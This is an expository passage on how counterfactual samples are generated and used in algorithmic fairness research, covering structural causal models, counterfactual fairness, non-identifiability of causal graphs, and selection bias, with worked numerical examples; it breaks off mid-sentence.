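# Counterfactual samples in fairness research and the causal models that data cannot identify

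## How counterfactual samples are made and used in fairness research

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that studies software used in decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a law school place, or release from jail. Much of this research compares groups, but a smaller part examines whether an individual would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Each applicant has only one record, so researchers compute a second one for the same person, with a different race or sex and other features altered to match. They then compare the software's outputs for the two records.

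That generated record is a counterfactual sample. The protected attribute is the trait that should not affect the decision. Researchers write it as A and usually simplify it to two values, 0 and 1.

Changing only A in a record does not answer the question, because other features depend on A. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a home address, which often predicts race fairly accurately. A person of another race might have lived elsewhere, gone to a different school and scored differently on a test. Deleting A from the data before training fails for the same reason. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars, and members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer who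 prices by car colour will overcharge that race, even if the insurer never uses race. To build a believable second record, a researcher needs a causal model of which features A affects and how.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

Most of this work uses structural causal models, a framework that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1990s. In such a model, each observed variable has an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and from unobserved inputs called background variables. The model also includes a probability distribution for the background variables, which stand for everything about a person that is not measured. For a test score, these might be talent, tutoring, a bad night's sleep and luck.

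*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) starts with a disease X and a symptom Y, related by Y = βX + U, where U is everything besides the disease that affects the symptom. This is a structural equation, which runs in one direction only, with X and U determining Y. Solving it for X is valid algebra, but the resulting formula makes the symptom appear to produce the disease. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright added arrows to such equations to show their direction. His diagrams led to today's causal graphs, which have an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects.

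The graph does not show the equations. An arrow from X to Y means only that X may directly affect Y, without specifying how or how much. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption, because it means that X has no direct effect on Y. The descendants of A are the variables that can be reached from A by following arrows. All other variables are non-descendants, which A does not affect directly or indirectly.

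An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X in the model with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The result can differ greatly from what is observed among people for whom X happened to equal x. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients always survive with a certain drug and survive 70% of the time without it. The others never survive with it and survive 30% of the time without it. Doctors tend to prescribe the drug when they see a symptom that appears only in resistant patients. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would.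 The drug looks good in the records because most of the people who got it were resistant.

### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions like these into three levels. The lowest is association, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. It is typically written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred. The second is intervention, such as what will happen if a shop doubles a price, written P(y | do(x)). The highest is counterfactuals, such as what Joe, who left college after two years and earns a certain salary, would earn had he finished. These are written P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*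 (2026) separates the upper two levels by time, with interventional questions typically concerning the future effect of an action and counterfactual questions concerning something that has already occurred.

Anyone who can answer the counterfactual questions about a system can also answer the questions at the lower levels, but the reverse does not hold. Sales records alone do not show what would happen if the price doubled, because customers may react in ways they never had reason to before. A randomised trial measures what a drug does on average, but the experimenter cannot run the trial again on the same patients without the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues proved more generally that data from one level almost always leave the questions above it undetermined. In their hospital example, the equations imply that about 2% of the patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug, but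 no experiment could determine this because those patients are dead.

The fairness question belongs at this top level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a typical counterfactual quantity, the distribution of an outcome under one treatment among people who actually received another. Replacing treatment with group membership and conditioning on everything in a person's record turns this into a counterfactual question about that person.

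A fairness criterion at the middle level, which experiments can sometimes reach, would require the average decision to be the same under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1). Kusner and colleagues object that this constrains only an average. A predictor could meet the requirement while treating half the population much worse for belonging to a group and the other half much better.

### Generating a counterfactual sample

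Pearl's recipe for computing a counterfactual has three steps, and nearly every counterfactual sample in fairness research comes from some version of them.

1. Abduction: infer the person's background variables from the person's record.
2. Action: replace the equation for the protected attribute with its other value.
3. Prediction: recompute the remaining variables from the changed attribute and the inferred background variables.

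The background variables stay fixed throughout, and this is the sense in which the generated record describes the same person.

An invented test shows the arithmetic. Scores, written X, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The mean is 50 in the group with A = 0 and 60 in the group with A = 1. The following equation reproduces those scores exactly:

X = 50 + 10A + 10U

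The background variable U is standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and independent of A. We call this the shift model because changing A moves every score by ten points.

Suppose a person has A = 0 and a score of 65. In the abduction step, solving 65 = 50 + 0 + 10U gives U = 1.5. The action step sets A to 1, and the prediction step computes 50 + 10 + 15 = 75. The counterfactual sample is a record with A = 1 and a score of 75. In the other direction, a person with A = 1 and a score of 65 has U = 0.5 and would have scored 55 with A = 0. Pearl derives the general rule that, in linear equations of this kind, the outcome changes by the coefficient times the change in the cause.

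In the shift model, the record determines U exactly, so each person has a single counterfactual score. Often, though, more than one combination of background values fits the record, as happens for most patients in the hospital example, where the variables take only the values yes and no. Abduction then gives a probability distribution instead of a number. For a patient who died untreated, it gives about a 2% probability that the patient was resistant, which is the source of the earlier 2%. To generate a sample, the researcher draws background values at random from the distribution and carries them through the other two steps, so one patient can have many counterfactual samples.

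This situation arises in Kusner and colleagues' main example, a model of law students. They assume that a student's knowledge, which is not observed, affects college grades, the admission test score and first-year law school grades. Race and sex affect all three too. Each score also varies randomly, so a student's record narrows down their knowledge without determining it exactly. The researchers use statistical software to estimate the probability distribution of the student's knowledge given that record.

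Abduction is generally the hard part. An exact calculation is possible only in special cases, for instance when all variables are discrete or all are normal (Karvanen, Tikka and Vihola, 2023, *Simulating counterfactuals*). Their algorithm draws some of the background values at random, solves for the rest so that the simulated record matches the real one, and then resamples the candidates so that likely ones appear more often. It can handle background variables that affect several observed variables at once. But like the three steps in general, it needs the complete equations and the complete distribution of the background variables, so a causal graph alone is not enough.

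The action step is also hard to interpret for race, because an experimenter can assign a drug but nobody can assign a person's race. Some scholars doubt that race can count as a cause at all. Kusner and colleagues treat "setting" race as shorthand for many more specific changes, each perhaps possible by itself though not all together. They add that experiments can test parts of the idea, such as randomising the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. This makes the step intelligible, but whoever writes the equations still has to decide which features of a life should change along with race.

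### Counterfactual fairness

With the recipe in hand, Kusner and colleagues could turn the intuitive question into a definition. Let Ŷ be the prediction that the software makes, and write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive with the protected attribute set to a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record with features x and attribute a, every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

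P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides condition on the same person's actual record, and only the hypothetical value of A differs. A person's prediction must have the same distribution in the actual world and in the world where A differs.

In practice, researchers examine the counterfactual gap, the difference between the predictor's output on a person and its output on that person's counterfactual sample. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores above 70 on the invented test. It rejects the person with A = 0 and a score of 65. In the shift model, this person would have scored 75 with A = 1 and been admitted. The rule is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though it applies the same cutoff to everyone and does not use A.

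Kusner and colleagues also proved that any predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. The proof follows the three steps. Abduction infers the background variables once, from the actual record, so their distribution is the same whichever value A is then set to. Action changes A, which by definition does not affect its non-descendants. Prediction therefore returns the same values for the non-descendants either way, and any function of them gives the same output.

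Background variables are non-descendants of A because nothing in the model causes them, so a predictor may use them once abduction has recovered them. In the shift model, a college could admit everyone with U above 1. The person with U = 1.5 gets in whether A is 0 or 1. Because U = (X − 50 − 10A)/10, the score cutoff is 60 for the group with A = 0 and 70 for the group with A = 1. The fair rule therefore needs A as an input, which surprises people who expect fairness to mean ignoring the attribute. Kusner and colleagues show the same thing in a linear version of the red car example. Predicting accidents from car colour alone is unfair, but a regression on both colour and race cancels the effect of race and recovers the driver's aggressiveness.

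How much a researcher must assume depends on which non-descendants of A are available. The option that assumes least uses only observed features that A does not affect, which requires knowing little more than the causal order of the variables. Such features may not exist. In the law school example, Kusner and colleagues think race and sex influence every score in the data, so this option leaves them nothing to predict with. They can instead postulate a hidden variable such as knowledge. The strongest option is to assume that each score equals a part explained by race and sex plus an individual remainder, and to use the remainders as the predictor's inputs. The shift model makes this kind of assumption. Stronger assumptions about the equations give the predictor more information about the individual.

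The definition does not require accuracy, so a predictor that returns the same number for everyone is counterfactually fair but useless. Some researchers also find the definition too strict, because it forbids any influence of A on the decision, even through a route they consider legitimate. Karvanen and colleagues use a narrower version for recruitment, in which changing a candidate's gender may change the given name on the application but leaves education at its actual value. Deciding which routes are fair requires moral as well as causal judgment.

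Demographic parity, an older criterion, requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in both groups: P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1). Checking it requires only the predictions and the group labels, with no causal model. The single cutoff of 70 fails, admitting about 2% of the group with A = 0 and 16% of the group with A = 1. The rule based on U passes, admitting 16% of each. But parity only compares group rates, so a college could also satisfy it by admitting 16% of one group by lottery and the top 16% of the other by score. If the lottery is for the group with A = 0, the person with U = 1.5 has a 16% chance of admission but would have been certain of it with A = 1.

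Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor satisfies demographic parity when it uses only the background variables and the record determines those variables exactly, as in the shift model.

Individual fairness, the other older criterion, requires similar people to receive similar predictions. Someone has to choose the measure of similarity, and whether a rule meets the criterion depends largely on that choice. If similar people are those with the same score, then two people who scored 65, one from each group, must get the same decision. The rule based on U violates this because it admits the one with A = 0 and rejects the one with A = 1. If similar people are those with the same U, then the person with A = 0 who scored 65 is similar to someone with A = 1 who scored 75, and the rule treats those two alike. A causal model supplies a measure of similarity, so any dispute about the model is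 also a dispute about the measure.

Researchers use counterfactual samples to train and audit predictors. In training, Kusner and colleagues draw several values of the background variables for each person and fit the predictor to those draws, together with any observed non-descendants of the protected attribute. For auditing, Karvanen and colleagues simulate loan applicants from a chosen causal model, generate their counterfactual versions, and compare the scores a credit model gives to each version. This method works on an opaque model and needs no data from real applicants. Kusner and colleagues also tested ordinary predictors on samples from a causal model they had fitted.

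### What the data can identify

The shift model is an assumption, so it matters which of its consequences data could confirm. A quantity is identifiable if the data distribution, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. In Pearl's definition, the quantity must have the same value in any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data distribution. Sample size doesn't affect whether a quantity is identifiable, because the definition assumes that the distribution is known perfectly.

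Two different causal models are observationally equivalent if they produce the same data distribution. In Pearl's example of a disease and a symptom, suppose both variables are normal with standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The disease may have an effect of 0.5 on the symptom, or it may have an effect of 0.2, with the other 0.3 of the correlation coming from a hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that affects both. Any set of patient records would fit both models equally well, so the effect is not identifiable unless the researcher assumes something about hidden common causes.

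Some causal quantities are identifiable under fairly mild assumptions. In the invented test, assume that A affects X and that no hidden common cause affects both. The background variables then have the same distribution in both groups, so the people with A = 1 are representative of everyone. Setting A to 1 for everyone would therefore give an average score of 60, the average already seen in that group. Likewise, setting A to 0 for everyone would give an average of 50. The average effect of A is ten points, whatever the form of the equation for X. This argument covers only averages, so it does not establish the score of 75, which belongs to one person.

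Fairness researchers mostly apply their methods to a few public datasets.

- The law school data come from a study of the class that entered American law schools in fall 1991, which the Law School Admission Council followed for five years because of rumours about very low bar passage rates among examinees of color, according to LSAC's *Predictors of Bar Passage* (1998). The version that Kusner and colleagues used has 21,790 students, with their admission test scores, earlier grades, first-year law school grades, race and sex.
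- COMPAS is a commercial tool for estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and the dataset of that name covers people whom it scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how the news organisation ProPublica assembled it for an audit of racial bias, matching the scores to criminal, jail and prison records.
- Adult is an extract from the March 1994 US Current Population Survey that lists people's sex, race, education and occupation, as *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) explains. Researchers use its 48,842 records, a count given in *Reranking individuals* (2024), to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

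Each of these people appears with only one race and one sex, and the invented test has the same limitation. With unlimited scores, a researcher could confirm that the shift model gives the right mean, spread and bell shape in each group. But the 75 also depends on the assumption that this person's U enters the equation in the same way under A = 1 as under A = 0, and other equations that fit the scores equally well give other numbers. Checking the 75 itself would require a record of the same person with A = 1, and no such record exists.

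## Why data do not settle the causal graph

The counterfactual score of 75 also depends on the graph behind the shift model, which has an arrow from group membership A to the test score X and no hidden common cause of the two. Researchers either draw such a graph from background knowledge or use an algorithm to search for one in the data. Data can rule out many graphs but usually leave several, and a predictor can be fair under one of these and unfair under another.

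### What data show about arrows

The arrows in a causal graph affect which variables are independent in the data. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds among cases with the same value of the third.

Suppose A is a person's religion, B is the district where the person lives, and C is the quality of the local school. Religion and school quality are correlated overall, but the correlation vanishes among people who live in the same district. Three graphs explain this pattern equally well:

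- A → B → C. Religion influences where people settle, and the district determines the school.
- A ← B ← C. Good schools draw families to a district, and people tend to take up the religion of their neighbours.
- A ← B → C. The district influences both religion and school quality.

No survey of these three variables can separate the graphs, however many people answer it. By Bayes' rule,

P(a) P(b | a) P(c | b) = P(c) P(b | c) P(a | b) = P(b) P(a | b) P(c | b),

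so any distribution that one graph can produce, the other two can produce as well. Yet they generate different counterfactual samples. If religion influences where people settle, a person of another religion might have lived in another district and gone to another school. In the other two graphs, the district and the school are non-descendants of religion, and the counterfactual sample leaves both as they were.

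Researchers can identify one arrangement of three variables from data, the one in which two arrows point at the same variable. Suppose a college admits people for either sporting talent or high grades, and that these are unrelated among applicants. They will be negatively related among admitted students, because a student with no sporting talent must have had the grades. Two unlinked causes of the same variable are therefore independent overall but dependent once that variable is held fixed, which is the reverse of the pattern for religion and schools.

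Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. Researchers draw the whole class as a single graph, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every member and a plain line where it differs (Maathuis and Nandy, 2015, *A review of some recent advances in causal inference*). The three graphs above become A – B – C.

Three variables allow 25 causal graphs without loops, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the second figure to show why nobody can go through the graphs by hand. Independences between variables can rule out graphs, but in data on people, nearly everything is correlated with nearly everything else. If no independences hold at all, all 3,628,800 ways of ordering ten variables from causes to effects fit the data equally well.

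Knowledge from outside the data rules out many of the candidate graphs. A test score cannot affect a person's sex at birth, and first-year law school grades cannot affect an admission test taken earlier. A researcher who only wants to find non-descendants of A to predict from may not need the rest of the graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) takes this approach.

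### Linear models in which the graph does not matter

The graphs in this large set all generate the same counterfactual sample when A has no causes in the model, A shares no hidden common cause with any feature, and every equation is linear and additive. Each feature then equals a constant, plus a fixed multiple of each of its direct causes, plus its own background variable.

To see why, start with any feature X and replace each feature on the right-hand side of its equation with that feature's own equation. Repeat until only A and background variables are left. The result always has the form

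X = m + tA + R,

where m is a constant and R is a weighted sum of background variables. The number t is the total effect of A on X. Maathuis and Nandy describe how to read it off a graph: multiply the coefficients along each directed path from A to X, then add up the paths.

When the protected attribute changes from a to a′, the background variables stay fixed, so R does too, and the score goes from X to X + (a′ − a)t.

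It remains to find t. Since nothing in the model causes A or affects both A and a feature, R is uncorrelated with A. The covariance of A with X is therefore t times the variance of A, and

X(a′) = X + (a′ − a) · Cov(A, X) / Var(A).

The right-hand side contains one person's record and two quantities that anyone can estimate from the data, but not the coefficients or the arrows between features. Of the 3,628,800 orderings of ten variables, the 362,880 that put A first all give the same answer. The result also holds when two features other than A have hidden common causes, because it requires only that R is uncorrelated with A.

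When A is either 0 or 1, the ratio is the difference between the two group means. In the invented test, that difference is ten points, so the formula gives 75 for the person with A = 0 and a score of 65.

Adding weekly study hours, H, to the test data illustrates the formula. Suppose that H averages 6 in the group with A = 0 and 8 in the group with A = 1, and that within each group it has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.6 with the score. Studying may raise scores, or students who do well may be encouraged to study more. Two models express these possibilities, each with independent standard normal background variables V and W.

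| Model | Equation for study hours | Equation for score |
|---|---|---|
| Study-first | H = 6 + 2A + 2V | X = 32 + 3H + 4A + 8W |
| Score-first | H = 0.12X + 0.8A + 1.6W | X = 50 + 10A + 10V |

Both models produce the distribution just described. Suppose the person with A = 0 who scored 65 studies 7 hours a week. Abduction gives V = 0.5 and W = 1.5 in the study-first model, and V = 1.5 and W = −0.5 in the score-first model. With A set to 1, both models give 9 hours and a score of 75.

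This makes fairness simple to check when the predictor is also linear. Its counterfactual gap is the same for every person and equals the difference between the two groups' average predictions. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, prove more generally that counterfactual fairness in linear additive models amounts to a single linear condition on the predictor's coefficients.

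### What breaks the result

The formula gives the total effect of A, but narrower definitions of fairness count only some causal paths as unfair. Which paths those are can depend on the decision. Plečko and Meinshausen use the example of physical strength, which is partly an effect of sex. An employer hiring for a physical job might reasonably consider strength, whereas an athletics programme recruiting students might not want to give men an advantage for it.

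Suppose a college decides that study hours are a legitimate reason for a higher score, so only the part of the group difference that does not run through H is unfair. The counterfactual sample then keeps this person's 7 hours. In the study-first model, the new score is 32 + 21 + 4 + 12 = 69. In the score-first model, no path from A to the score passes through study hours, so the score is still 75. With the admission cutoff at 70, this person's rejection is unfair under the score-first model but not under the study-first model, even though both models fit the same data perfectly.

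**The equations are not linear and additive.** Suppose both graphs and all the group averages stay the same, but study hours and scores are correlated in the group with A = 0 and unrelated in the other. No additive model can produce this, because A changes how strongly the two are related. The study-first model still gives 9 hours for the person's counterfactual sample. In the score-first model, hours no longer depend on the score when A = 1, so they equal 8 + 2W, which is 7. Both models still give a score of 75. A scholarship for anyone who studies at least 8 hours a week would be unfair to this person in the study-first model and fair in the score-first one.

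**The protected attribute has causes.** *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that decides which teachers to fire. The protected attribute, which should not count, is whether a teacher's class began the year with low scores. The school's neighbourhood affects both this attribute and the firing decision. In the data, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-scoring classes and 5.8% of the others, which looks fair. But in high-income neighbourhoods it fires 25% of the teachers with low-scoring classes and under 7% of the rest. This difference is not visible in the overall rates because few classes in those neighbourhoods start low. If every teacher had a low-scoring class, the system would fire 13%, and if none did, about 4.4%.

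This calculation assumes that the neighbourhood is a cause of A. If it were an effect of A, we should compare the raw rates instead, and the total effect would be zero. The data fit both directions because all three variables are linked. Common sense settles the direction here, because a class's scores cannot move its school. It helps less with race and neighbourhood, where people can argue for influence in either direction.

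If the causes of A are known and measured, a linear model can still be used to estimate A's total effect. Maathuis and Nandy show that this effect is the coefficient of A in a regression that also includes A's direct causes. Kusner and colleagues instead require that the causes of a protected attribute be protected too. Otherwise, a predictor that does not use a person's race could still discriminate by the mother's race.

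**A hidden common cause affects both A and X.** Return to the test scores alone, and let A again be religion. Suppose every family in the north of a country has A = 1 and every family in the south has A = 0, and that northern schools add ten points to everyone's score. Let Z be 1 for the north and 0 for the south. Nobody recorded it. The equations are

A = Z and X = 50 + 10Z + 10U.

The group averages are 50 and 60 and the standard deviation is 10, as in the shift model. But setting A to 1 replaces only the equation for A, so the person stays in the south, at the same school, with the same U of 1.5, and the score is still 65.

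One predictor uses the raw score X, and the other subtracts the group difference to get X − 10A. Their outputs for this person are as follows.

| Predictor | Actual output | Counterfactual output, shift model | Counterfactual output, hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 65 | 75 (gap of 10) | 65 (no gap) |
| X − 10A | 65 | 65 (no gap) | 55 (gap of 10) |

Under each model, one predictor is fair and the other is unfair, but which one is fair depends on the model. If the hidden-cause model is correct, a researcher who corrects the scores based on the shift model would introduce the dependence on religion that the correction was meant to remove.

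As with Pearl's disease and symptom, the data also fit any split between these two extremes. If northern schools account for four of the ten points and religion for the other six, the counterfactual score is 71. Sensitivity analysis therefore varies the strength of the hidden cause and reports how the fairness result changes.

### Group membership as a randomised trial

Ruling out hidden common causes of A is a strong assumption. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, observe that almost every counterfactual fairness model they found assumes that A has no causes and that the background variables are independent of one another. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that the features people would have had with A = a are independent of the group they actually belong to.

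This condition made the people with A = 1 in the test example representative of everyone. A randomised trial guarantees it because a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the two arms are alike in everything else. Race, religion and disability are not assigned at random, so the condition is not guaranteed for them.

Fawkes and colleagues point out what the condition implies for the law school data, which is that if the men who applied had been born female, all of them would still have gone to college and taken the admission test, and their grades and scores would have matched those of the women who applied. The authors doubt this even for recent applicants. For the 1950s it is plainly false, since most men at college then would probably not have gone had they been born female.

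They also consider a disability that halves the hours a person can study. Someone who applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional, and would have been an outstanding applicant without it. Under the usual models, the same person without the disability would be an average applicant, so a predictor that counts as fair under those models gives no credit for what the person overcame.

The problem here is selection, meaning that people enter a dataset partly because of their features. Suppose the shift model is true for a whole population, but the dataset contains only people who scored at least 60. People with A = 0 get in only if U is at least 1, while people with A = 1 get in if U is at least 0. The average scores in the dataset are about 65.3 for A = 0 and 68.0 for A = 1. This difference is only 2.7 points, although the effect of A is ten points, so the linear formula turns a score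 of 65 into about 68 instead of the correct 75.

The college that admits applicants for sporting talent or high grades is an example of the same mechanism. Selecting people by something that both A and U affect makes A and U dependent among those selected, even if they were independent in the population.

Fawkes and colleagues start from the best case for the usual models: they consider only sex, and assume that sex at birth is as good as random in the general population. They prove that even then, a model of the usual kind fitted to the dataset can produce the true counterfactuals only if selection into the dataset satisfies a balance condition. The condition is that two ratios are equal for every profile of features. The first is a person's chance of entering the dataset divided by the entry rate for their sex. The second is the chance that the same person would have entered if born the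 other sex, divided by the entry rate for that sex.

The Adult income data fail this test. Its compilers kept only survey respondents who worked more than zero hours a week, earned more than $100 a year, and met some similar rules. Women are about half the population but only about a third of the dataset, so their entry rate was roughly 0.48 times that of men. A woman who met all the rules had a probability of entry of 1. For the same ratio to hold for her, her probability of entry as a man would have to be 1/0.48, or about 2.1, which is impossible. Therefore, no model of the usual kind gives correct counterfactuals for sex on these data, whatever the true causal model may be.

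The test can show that data violate the balance condition, but not that they satisfy it. In the law school data, a violation would be certain if some combination of grades and test scores made a woman more than about 75% likely to apply. No written rule guarantees that such a combination exists, so Fawkes and colleagues rely on a more general argument. The balance condition holds if there is no selection, as in a census, or if selection is unrelated to the features, as in a random sample. Otherwise it holds only if the influences on selection cancel out exactly. Law school applicants are not a random sample, and nobody has offered a reason to expect the influences to cancel.

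A defender of the usual models could say that the counterfactual should change sex only at the moment of application and leave everything earlier as it was. Fawkes and colleagues reply that grades and test scores come before the application, so the counterfactual sample should keep them and change only the recorded sex. Another defence limits the question to people who would have entered the dataset whichever sex they had been born, but no one can say who they are.

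The premise that sex is random at birth is only approximate, as the authors accept. They set race aside because they find ignorability implausible for race even in the whole population, and race is the protected attribute in much of this research. They argue that the usual models, when wrong, give a predictor demographic parity within the dataset but no causal guarantee.

### Graphs from discovery algorithms

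Causal discovery algorithms search for a graph, or an equivalence class of graphs, that fits a dataset. The PC algorithm begins with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line whenever a statistical test finds the pair independent, either outright or given other variables. It then adds arrowheads where the pattern of independences requires them. Greedy equivalence search (GES) adds and removes lines to maximise a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity.

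Both methods need assumptions that data cannot fully check. They assume that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes, and that no measured variables share a hidden common cause. FCI, a variant of PC, drops the second assumption. For BOSS, a more recent score-based method, Valério and colleagues also list the conditions that the records are independent draws from one distribution and that there is no selection bias.

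Another assumption, faithfulness, is that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that cancel out. Suppose membership of a group lowers pay by five points directly and raises it by five points through education. Group and pay are then uncorrelated, so an algorithm that relies on faithfulness will delete the line between them, and the resulting graph will show no direct discrimination. Exact cancellation is unlikely by chance, but it is what an employer or government aims for when it tries to close a pay gap.

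Some algorithms return a single graph by making stronger assumptions. The best-known, LiNGAM, requires linear equations and background variables that are not normally distributed. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, tested it on data simulated from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. With uniformly distributed background variables, LiNGAM recovered the whole graph. With normally distributed ones, it returned a graph with several errors and no warning. On the normal data, PC, FCI and GES each found all seven links from 100,000 records but could determine the direction of only four. More records would not have revealed the direction of the other three.

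Binkytė and colleagues ran PC, FCI and GES on fairness datasets and computed measures of discrimination from each resulting graph. Where an algorithm left a link without a direction, they tried every permitted direction and reported the range of results.

One analysis of COMPAS used five variables: race, sex, age, prior offences and whether the person reoffended. The estimated total effect of race on reoffending ranged from 0.050 to 0.125, depending on the algorithm and the arrow directions chosen. PC and FCI found a direct arrow from race to reoffending, but GES did not. The analysis counts any direct effect as discrimination, so whether it finds this kind of discrimination depends only on the choice of algorithm.

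Indirect discrimination, defined as the effect of race that passes through age or sex and not through prior offences, changed most. In PC's equivalence class, the graph with arrows from race to both age and sex gave 0.096 against Black defendants. Reversing only the arrow between race and age changed this to 0.064 in their favour.

On the Adult data, the total effect of sex on income varied only from 0.157 to 0.196 across the GES graphs. Indirect discrimination ranged from −0.003, practically zero, to 0.184 across the PC and FCI graphs, again because of one arrow between sex and age. In a longer version, Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022) found a total effect of sex on occupation close to 0.3 in size for every graph of the Dutch census. For a German credit dataset, PC gave total effects from 0.021 to 0.074, while GES produced no path from sex to default.

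Part of this spread comes from graphs that nobody should accept, such as those in which age causes race or sex. Binkytė and colleagues told the algorithms which variables came earlier in time but put race, sex and age on the same level, so the algorithms could still draw arrows into race and sex. If a researcher forbids those arrows, the total effect equals the difference between the group rates (0.125 for COMPAS), whatever the rest of the graph looks like. The split between direct and indirect effects would still depend on the graph.

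The opposite arrow is hardly more credible, though, because race does not cause age either. The age difference between Black and white defendants in Broward County more plausibly reflects who gets arrested, and the age difference between men and women in Adult more plausibly reflects who has paid work. Both explanations involve selection, which an arrow in either direction does not represent.

Some researchers now supplement the data with outside knowledge. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) describes a method that consults a large language model about the links between variables and compares the resulting fairness pathways with those from other discovery algorithms. Valério and colleagues let the user forbid or require particular arrows, then audit a predictor across many of the remaining graphs. A language model or an expert can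 say that a test score does not cause a person's sex, but ruling out a hidden common cause requires knowing how people came to be in the dataset, which cannot be learned from the column names.

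## Why the right graph is not enough

Suppose a researcher has solved all of these problems. The data come from a census, so selection is not an issue. The graph has one arrow, from group membership A to the test score X, and the researcher knows that it is correct and that A and X share no hidden common cause. Even so, nobody can work out what the person with A = 0 and a score of 65 would have scored with A = 1. The group averages give the average effect of A on scores, but not how that effect varies from person to person.

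### One graph, many equations

Think of each person as having two potential scores: X(0), the score with A = 0, and X(1), the score with A = 1. The dataset contains only one of them per person. In the shift model a single background variable U produces both, so X(1) is always ten points above X(0). The graph does not require this. A researcher could equally give each person two background variables, U₀ and U₁, and let A determine which one enters the score:

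X = 50 + 10U₀ when A = 0
X = 60 + 10U₁ when A = 1

U₀ and U₁ are standard normal, independent of A, and have correlation ρ with each other. Any ρ from −1 to 1 gives a valid structural causal model with the same one-arrow graph. Since U₀ and U₁ affect only X, the model has no hidden common cause.

The correlation determines the coupling, the rule that pairs scores in one group with scores in the other. At ρ = 1 the two background variables are equal and the model reduces to the shift model. At ρ = −1 they are mirror images, so the best scorer in one group would have been the worst in the other. At ρ = 0 a person's score in one group carries no information about their score in the other.

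Now run the three steps for the person who scored 65. Abduction gives U₀ = 1.5, as before. The record does not reveal U₁, but two correlated normal variables obey a standard rule: given U₀ = 1.5, U₁ is normal with mean 1.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Setting A to 1 and recomputing the score then gives a normal distribution with

mean 60 + 15ρ and standard deviation 10√(1 − ρ²).

| ρ | Mean counterfactual score | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring above 70 |
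|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 73.5 | 4.4 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 8.7 | 39% |
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 16% |
| −1 | 45 | 0 | 0% |

All of these models fit the test data equally well, because ρ does not affect the mean, spread or shape of the scores in either group.

A randomised experiment would not reveal the correlation between X(0) and X(1). If someone could assign A by tossing a coin at birth, one arm would give a sample of X(0) and the other a sample of X(1), with the same two bell curves as before. Estimating the correlation requires measuring both quantities on the same people, and nobody is in both arms.

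Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with only yes-or-no variables. In one model of a medical trial, a coin toss decides whether each patient recovers, and the treatment does nothing. In another, the coin toss decides whether each patient recovers only with the treatment or only without it. In both models, half the patients in each arm recover. But a patient who had the treatment and died would have died anyway under the first model, and was killed by the treatment under the second.

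Setting ρ = 1 is a strong assumption about people, though many readers will find it the natural choice. The individual effect, X(1) − X(0), averages ten points in all these models, and its standard deviation is 10√(2(1 − ρ)). The standard deviation is zero only when ρ = 1, which means that group membership changes everyone's score by the same ten points. At ρ = 0, about 24% of people would score lower with A = 1 than with A = 0, even though the group with A = 1 does better on average.

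Negative values of ρ look far-fetched for a test score, since a child who learns quickly in one group would presumably learn fairly quickly in the other. This judgment is sensible, but it rests on knowledge of children and schools rather than on the scores, and it gives no reason to prefer a ρ of exactly 1 to one of 0.8. If the two groups attend different schools, some children will suit one kind of school better than the other, and ρ will be below 1.

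### What the correlation does to a fairness verdict

The predictor X − 10A is counterfactually fair under the shift model. Its output is 50 + 10U₀ for a person with A = 0, and 50 + 10U₁ for the same person with A = 1. The counterfactual gap is therefore 10(U₁ − U₀), up to sign, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 10√(2(1 − ρ)). The average size of a zero-mean normal variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so

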